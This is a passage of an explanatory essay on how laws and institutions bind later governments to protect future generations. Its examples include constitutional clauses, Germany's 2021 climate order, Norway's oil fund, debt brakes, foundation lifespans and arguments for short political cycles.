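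Binding later governments matters most when a loss is permanent. An old forest, for example, survives only if every government spares it. Suppose each new government has a one-in-ten chance of wanting to fell it, independently of the others. Over a century of four-year terms, the forest has about a 7% chance of surviving. If two governments in a row had to approve the felling, that chance would rise to about 80%.

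Sweden has a similar rule for its constitution, which parliament can normally change only by voting twice with an election in between. The same party often wins two elections in a row, so such a rule would protect the wood less well than calculated.

### Constitutional duties to future generations

Most constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, and courts can often strike down laws that conflict with them. A constitutional clause could therefore be a strong commitment. Araujo and Koessler (2021) found in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations, up from fewer than ten before the late 1960s.

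Constitutional clauses about future generations differ greatly in legal force. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues give examples from several countries in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*. Kenya's preamble expresses a determination to sustain the environment for future generations, which is mainly symbolic. Malawi lists respect for their rights among its policy goals. The Dominican Republic gives the state a duty to prevent pollution for their benefit, and Bolivia extends a right to a healthy environment to them. Duties and rights are more likely than preambles or policy goals to give someone grounds for a lawsuit.

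Few lawsuits have succeeded. According to *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), most constitutional references to future generations are now state duties, but no court had yet enforced a right explicitly held by future generations. *Future Generations in Constitutional Law* (Fuente Bravo, 2020) found many mentions of responsibility towards future generations in European constitutions, but they were almost never applied in practice. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the constitution's environmental clause has legal force, but it set a very high threshold for using it and upheld oil exploration licences in the Barents Sea.

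A constitutional clause can also protect future generations without mentioning them. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a plan to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. The court relied on a constitutional right to live in an unpolluted environment, which it read as covering future generations too. The number of constitutions that mention future generations is therefore a poor guide to how well courts protect those generations. Protection also depends on who can sue, and in Kenya people can sue over a threat to the environment without showing that anyone has suffered a loss.

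Bhutan's constitution makes an unusually exact commitment to keep at least 60% of the country under forest "for all time", which anyone can check with satellite images. But forest covers about 71% of Bhutan, so the clause has not yet had to stop a government from clearing too much, and Averchenkova and colleagues credit sustained political will for the country's forest cover. The rule also measures only area, so if the regional government adopted it, a hectare of conifer plantation would count as much as a hectare of the four-hundred-year-old wood.

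### The German climate order of 2021

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits until then for each sector of the economy, such as transport, but for later years it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. Several groups challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court, including children, people living on the German coast, and people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

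Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the environment on which life depends, partly out of responsibility to later generations. The Federal Constitutional Court treated this duty as legally binding. Its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) explain that democratic politics follows election cycles, so it risks responding too little to long-term ecological problems, and that future generations have no voice in it. If parliament alone could decide what Article 20a meant, the article could not correct these problems.

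Parliament had based the Act on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and the court held Parliament to that goal rather than choosing one itself.

A limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions, because temperature rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide people have released. Germany's environmental advisory council estimated that the country could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. The estimate assumed a warming limit of 1.75°C, a 67% chance of staying within it, and a share of the world's remaining emissions equal to Germany's 1.1% share of world population. The emissions that the Act allowed until 2030 would use up most of this amount. The court considered the estimate sound but too uncertain to prove that the Act's emission limits violated Article 20a.

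The complainants won on a different ground, their own future freedom. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so once Germany had nearly exhausted its emissions budget, Article 20a would require the state to restrict what people do, perhaps drastically. Each tonne emitted today leaves less for later and is hard to remove from the atmosphere. The Act was therefore already limiting what people could do after 2030, and the state had to justify that limit while it could still change course.

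Delaying emissions cuts means they must be made much faster. Suppose a country has an emissions budget of 100 units and emits 9 a year. If it starts cutting immediately at a steady pace, it can take 22 years to reach zero. If it keeps emitting 9 a year for ten years, it has only 10 units left and must reach zero in a little over two years.

The judges then applied the principle of proportionality, which bars the state from imposing excessive burdens. Under this principle, one generation may not use up much of the carbon budget with little effort if this forces drastic emissions cuts on the next. The judges could not tell whether life after 2030 would become unacceptably restricted, but they found the risk serious enough that parliament had to take precautions. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021)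 gives parliament's deadline as the end of 2022.

The court wanted plans to look further ahead, but did not ask for them to be made less often. It criticised the Act for requiring only one further plan, in 2025, and wanted parliament to specify how often new plans would follow. It also wanted each plan to reach far enough ahead for people to develop and adopt clean technology in time. Dutch water planners already work in a similar way.

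The complainants lost on several other points. The court did not find that Germany had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, and it refused to let two environmental associations sue on nature's behalf.

### Whose rights the order protects

The winning argument concerned people already alive. The IACL-AIDC Blog post *The Future Rights of Present Generations* explains that constitutional rights for future generations gained support in the 1970s, when environmental harm seemed distant, but that the relevant dates are now much closer. Someone aged 15 at the time of the order will be only 44 in 2050, so the court could protect her later freedom without deciding whether people not yet born have rights.

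*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that lawyers should avoid rights for future generations and use more coherent legal tools. Düvel and Schmidt defend such rights, arguing that people in 2150 will have rights when they exist and that actions taken now can violate them, just as a bomb with a long timer can injure someone born after it was planted. The German order does not depend on resolving this dispute, but its method is less useful for buried waste that will leak in 2150, because no living person's freedom is at stake.

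### What followed the order

Parliament responded within three months. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that parliament moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045, raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55% to 65%, and added a target of 88% for 2040. The court had not required a higher target for 2030, so ministers who already wanted stronger cuts probably used the order to win support for them.

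A later government loosened the rules for meeting the targets. In its summary of a new complaint, the Sabin Center, a research centre that tracks climate lawsuits, says that an amendment in force since July 2024 replaced binding yearly limits for each sector with a total for the whole economy over several years. The government must act only if forecasts show that emissions will exceed the total. The complainants object that the amended Act provides little control over emissions after 2030 and none after 2040. A constitutional duty can thus keep a distant target in the law while governments weaken the yearly limits meant to ensure that it is met.

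In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*. It held that the right to respect for private and family life obliges states to protect people from serious effects of climate change. States must set a timetable for reaching carbon neutrality, with interim targets, and Switzerland had failed to do so. The court also warned that short-term interests could prevail over sustainable policy in politics. Unlike the German court, it accepted a case from an association, but it rejected the claims of four individual women because climate change did not affect them severely enough.

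In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states have a legal duty to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if they have not joined the climate treaties. A state that breaches this duty may have to compensate other states. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing duties, not as a separate duty. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in national courts.

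### Norway's oil fund

South Sudan's constitution requires the government to put some of its oil revenue into a fund for future generations. Averchenkova and colleagues report that the fund was still not fully working by 2026. Norway has had far more success with weaker legal rules. It set up its oil fund by an ordinary law in 1990, and the limit on spending from it is a political agreement that parliament could abandon by a simple majority.

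Norway's government pays its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Under a spending rule adopted in 2001, the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. If a fund of 100 units earns 3% after inflation and the government spends 3 units, the fund keeps its value and can pay the same amount every year. Governments may spend more in a recession but should spend less in a boom. The government originally assumed a return of 4%, but cut this to 3% in 2017.

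At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner (more than $2 trillion), or nearly 4 million kroner for each resident. The government's original budget for 2026 drew on about 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund.

The rule has probably lasted because the main parties support it and because it lets them spend a good deal now. Each government can spend the return without touching the capital, so both today's voters and later ones benefit. A rule requiring the first generation to save everything would have been harder to keep. But the percentage limit restrains spending less as the fund grows, since 3% of a very large fund can pay for a lot of new spending that later governments will find hard to cut if share prices fall.

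Norway invests its oil revenue in a fund for later generations instead of spending it all now. But money cannot make up for all the harm the oil does. Carbon dioxide from the oil will still be warming the planet in 2100, when the fund will be paying Norwegian pensions, and most of the people affected will have no claim on the fund.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany added a debt brake to its constitution in 2009. In normal times, it limits the federal government's yearly borrowing to 0.35% of the country's economic output, or about €15 billion in 2024. It was meant to stop each government from leaving its bills to later taxpayers.

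Critics say the brake protected those taxpayers from debt but left them with worn-out bridges and railways. The rule covers only half of a terminal value, because it counts the state's debts but ignores the condition of its assets. A government that borrows €1 billion to repair bridges breaks the limit sooner, while one that lets them decay appears thrifty, although later taxpayers will have to pay for the repairs. The rule also makes current taxpayers bear most of the cost of a bridge that people may use for eighty years.

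The debt brake cannot fully explain Germany's low public investment. Investment had barely kept up with wear and tear since the early 2000s, before the brake existed, and many of the neglected roads and schools belong to local authorities, which the brake does not directly limit.

About 85% of Swiss voters approved a debt brake in 2001. The rule limits spending according to the state of the economy, allowing deficits in bad years that surpluses in good years should offset. Parliament can exceed the limit in an emergency if it plans to repay the money. Averchenkova and colleagues report that Switzerland has one of Europe's lowest debt levels and that federal investment has grown since the brake took effect. This is evidence that a debt rule does not have to leave infrastructure underfunded, though Switzerland is also rich and began with less debt than many of its neighbours.

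Germany's constitution protects later generations from government debt through the debt brake and from emissions through Article 20a, and it does not rank one duty above the other. The two duties came into conflict in November 2023, when the Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The same court had ordered better climate plans two years earlier.

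In March 2025 Germany's parliament loosened the debt brake by exempting most defence spending above 1% of economic output and letting the federal states borrow a little. It also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the constitution now allows a special fund for additional investment to reach climate neutrality by 2045. Over its twelve years, the fund allows an average of about €42 billion a year, nearly three times the old annual borrowing limit.

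Changing Germany's debt brake required a two-thirds majority, which influenced when the reform was passed. Parties that might have blocked it had just won more than a third of the seats in the new parliament, so the old parliament met again and passed it a week before the new one took over. The debt brake had bound governments for years, but its supporters could not prevent a large coalition from changing it quickly. Money from the fund has to be additional to a reasonable level of ordinary investment. Otherwise a government could use the fund to pay for existing projects and spend the savings on tax cuts, leaving later generations with more debt and no additional infrastructure.

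### When an institution should last for ever

Institutions can bind their successors by fixing their own lifespan. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) models three kinds of charitable foundation. One must continue forever, another must close on a set date, and the third lets its later board decide.

If the same well-meaning person invests in a foundation and later decides whether to close it, keeping that choice open is never worse than a permanent charter, because she can always continue if that turns out best. Such a charter helps only when someone else has to invest early and fears that the board will close the foundation before the work pays off.

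Suppose a foundation takes over the minority-language nursery. Good and bad times are equally likely. Without any extra effort from the manager, running the nursery is worth 10 units in good times and −11 in bad ones. If she puts e units of effort into building up its staff and methods, the nursery is worth e more, but only if it stays open. The effort reduces her own payoff by 0.01e², and she receives a fifth of the benefit, perhaps through her reputation. No contract can pay her for the effort itself.

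| | Permanent foundation | Board may close it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 10 | 5 |
| Value in good times | 20 | 15 |
| Value in bad times | −1 | 0, because it closes |
| Cost of the effort | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average value after that cost | 8.5 | 7.25 |

The permanent foundation does better even though it wastes a unit whenever times are bad. The manager works harder because she knows the nursery will survive, and the benefit in good times outweighs the waste. If running the nursery in bad times were worth less than −13.5 before counting her work, the advantage would disappear.

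A rule that permanently binds the board to keep the nursery open is a substitute for rewarding the manager properly. If she received the full benefit of her effort, she would invest 50 units, and a sensible board would keep the nursery open in bad times without the rule. A foundation does not need to bind its board forever if a contract can protect the early investment.

A fixed closing date helps with the opposite problem, a board that keeps a foundation going because its members enjoy their positions. Suppose a foundation's yearly value to the public is 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6. Closing after the third year gives a total of 18, while continuing to the fifth reduces it to 10. A closing date in the charter prevents that loss. The best date may be somewhat later if a longer life would encourage more effort at the start.

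Jaag also separates a foundation's lifespan from how it uses its money. A permanent foundation can spend much of its capital when it finds a good use for the money, and one with a closing date can save for a difficult project. A teacher who needs ten years to train others in the language needs a reliable ten-year grant, not a foundation that lasts for centuries. A permanent foundation could also give each of its programmes a limited life. The model identifies the conditions under which each charter would be best, but it includes no data on real foundations, so it doesn't show how common those conditions are.

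### The case for short cycles

Short terms let voters remove a bad government before it does more harm. If terms lasted twelve years instead of four, voters might have to wait up to twelve years to remove a government that was ruining the schools. Commitment devices weaken this protection, because a government's rules can stay in force after it loses an election. Governments can also use these devices for bad aims, for example by signing a thirty-year contract for a coal power station with cancellation penalties that no successor could afford.

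Frequent review also corrects mistakes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that officials cannot list every aim, option and consequence before they decide, and that they do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy. Each step gives them evidence about the next, and errors stay small enough to correct. People who disagree about aims can often agree on a step. One official may want a flood bank to protect houses and another may want it to create jobs, but both can vote for it.

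A confident long-range plan can do great harm. China's leaders introduced the one-child policy around 1980, after seeing century-long population projections. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) traces these to the missile scientist Song Jian and his colleagues. They calculated that the population would exceed 4 billion by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. The average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three by 1979. Officials enforced the policy with fines and, in many cases, forced abortions and sterilisations.

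China's government kept the one-child policy until the end of 2015, more than twenty years after fertility had fallen below the level needed to replace the population. By 2022 the population was shrinking. Demographers disagree about how many births the policy prevented, because incomes and education were rising too. But Chinese demographers had urged the government to relax it since the early 2000s, and voters had no way to remove the leaders who refused.

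Binding rules also impose the values of the dead on the living. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from tables of life expectancy that laws and constitutions should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults who had accepted them would be dead. Clauses meant to help future people are especially awkward because they restrict those same people, who cannot consent to them and may find them very hard to repeal.

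Even a sensible rule may have little claim to bind anyone if its makers adopted it carelessly. Spain's parliament added a deficit limit to the constitution in 2011 after little debate and without a referendum. Later parliaments need a three-fifths majority to change the limit.

### Replies to the case for short cycles

The Chinese example is evidence against rigid plans more than against long planning horizons. A government could have looked a century ahead and still revised its birth policy every few years as fertility fell. Lindblom's method also has a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. Officials who consider only small changes may overlook better options. They may also cut down a wood in steps too small to look like mistakes.

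Earlier decisions constrain later people even when no law binds them. Averchenkova and colleagues suggest that a failure to act on climate change may bind later people more severely than a constitution would. A parliament in 2150 can repeal a clause that protects the wood, but it cannot undo the felling if the wood has already been cut down. This argument for binding later governments is convincing when losses are irreversible. It is much weaker as a case for a permanent limit on deficits, because later governments can usually repay debt or raise taxes, at a cost.

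Düvel and Schmidt compare commitment devices with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison fits a government that wants to protect its own plans from temptation before the next election better than it fits a constitution, because Ulysses bound only himself, while the people who write a constitution also bind later generations. Düvel and Schmidt acknowledge that this is a real loss of self-government, but argue that it can be worth accepting when it is small and the threat to later people's basic rights is serious.

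A referendum after long public debate gives a rule more authority than a hurried vote in parliament, though people born later still have no part in it. Jefferson's proposal that laws expire after a fixed period would give every generation a say, but it would make long projects less certain and therefore less popular. A scheduled review avoids much of this uncertainty if the rule stays in force unless people vote to change it. Fourteen American states, for example, regularly ask voters whether to hold a convention on the state constitution.

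Rules can also protect later people's options without dictating their aims. Sustainability Science's *Our Posterity* (2026) describes this as conserving their options so that they can make a world of their own. The German court reasoned similarly, holding that later generations should not have to live in "radical abstinence" to preserve nature. Rules of this kind would cover basic needs, such as clean water, and make irreversible steps slower or harder. As with the quasi-option value of an uncut wood, the benefit comes from leaving the decision to people who will know more.

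A regional government could require two successive councils, with an election between them, to approve felling an ancient wood for a road. A single impatient government could then no longer make the choice for everyone after it. Voters in 2150 could still choose the road, but they would have to wait at most a few years longer for it.

No rule that preserves options for later people is completely neutral. Land kept as woodland cannot be used for houses, which disadvantages families who need homes now. Somebody also has to decide which options deserve protection. To keep a minority language available, the government could give nursery classes in that language their own fund and review it every ten years, continuing it unless the council votes to stop. This would use everyone's taxes to favour one group's culture, but it would leave later people a choice that they would lose if the classes closed.
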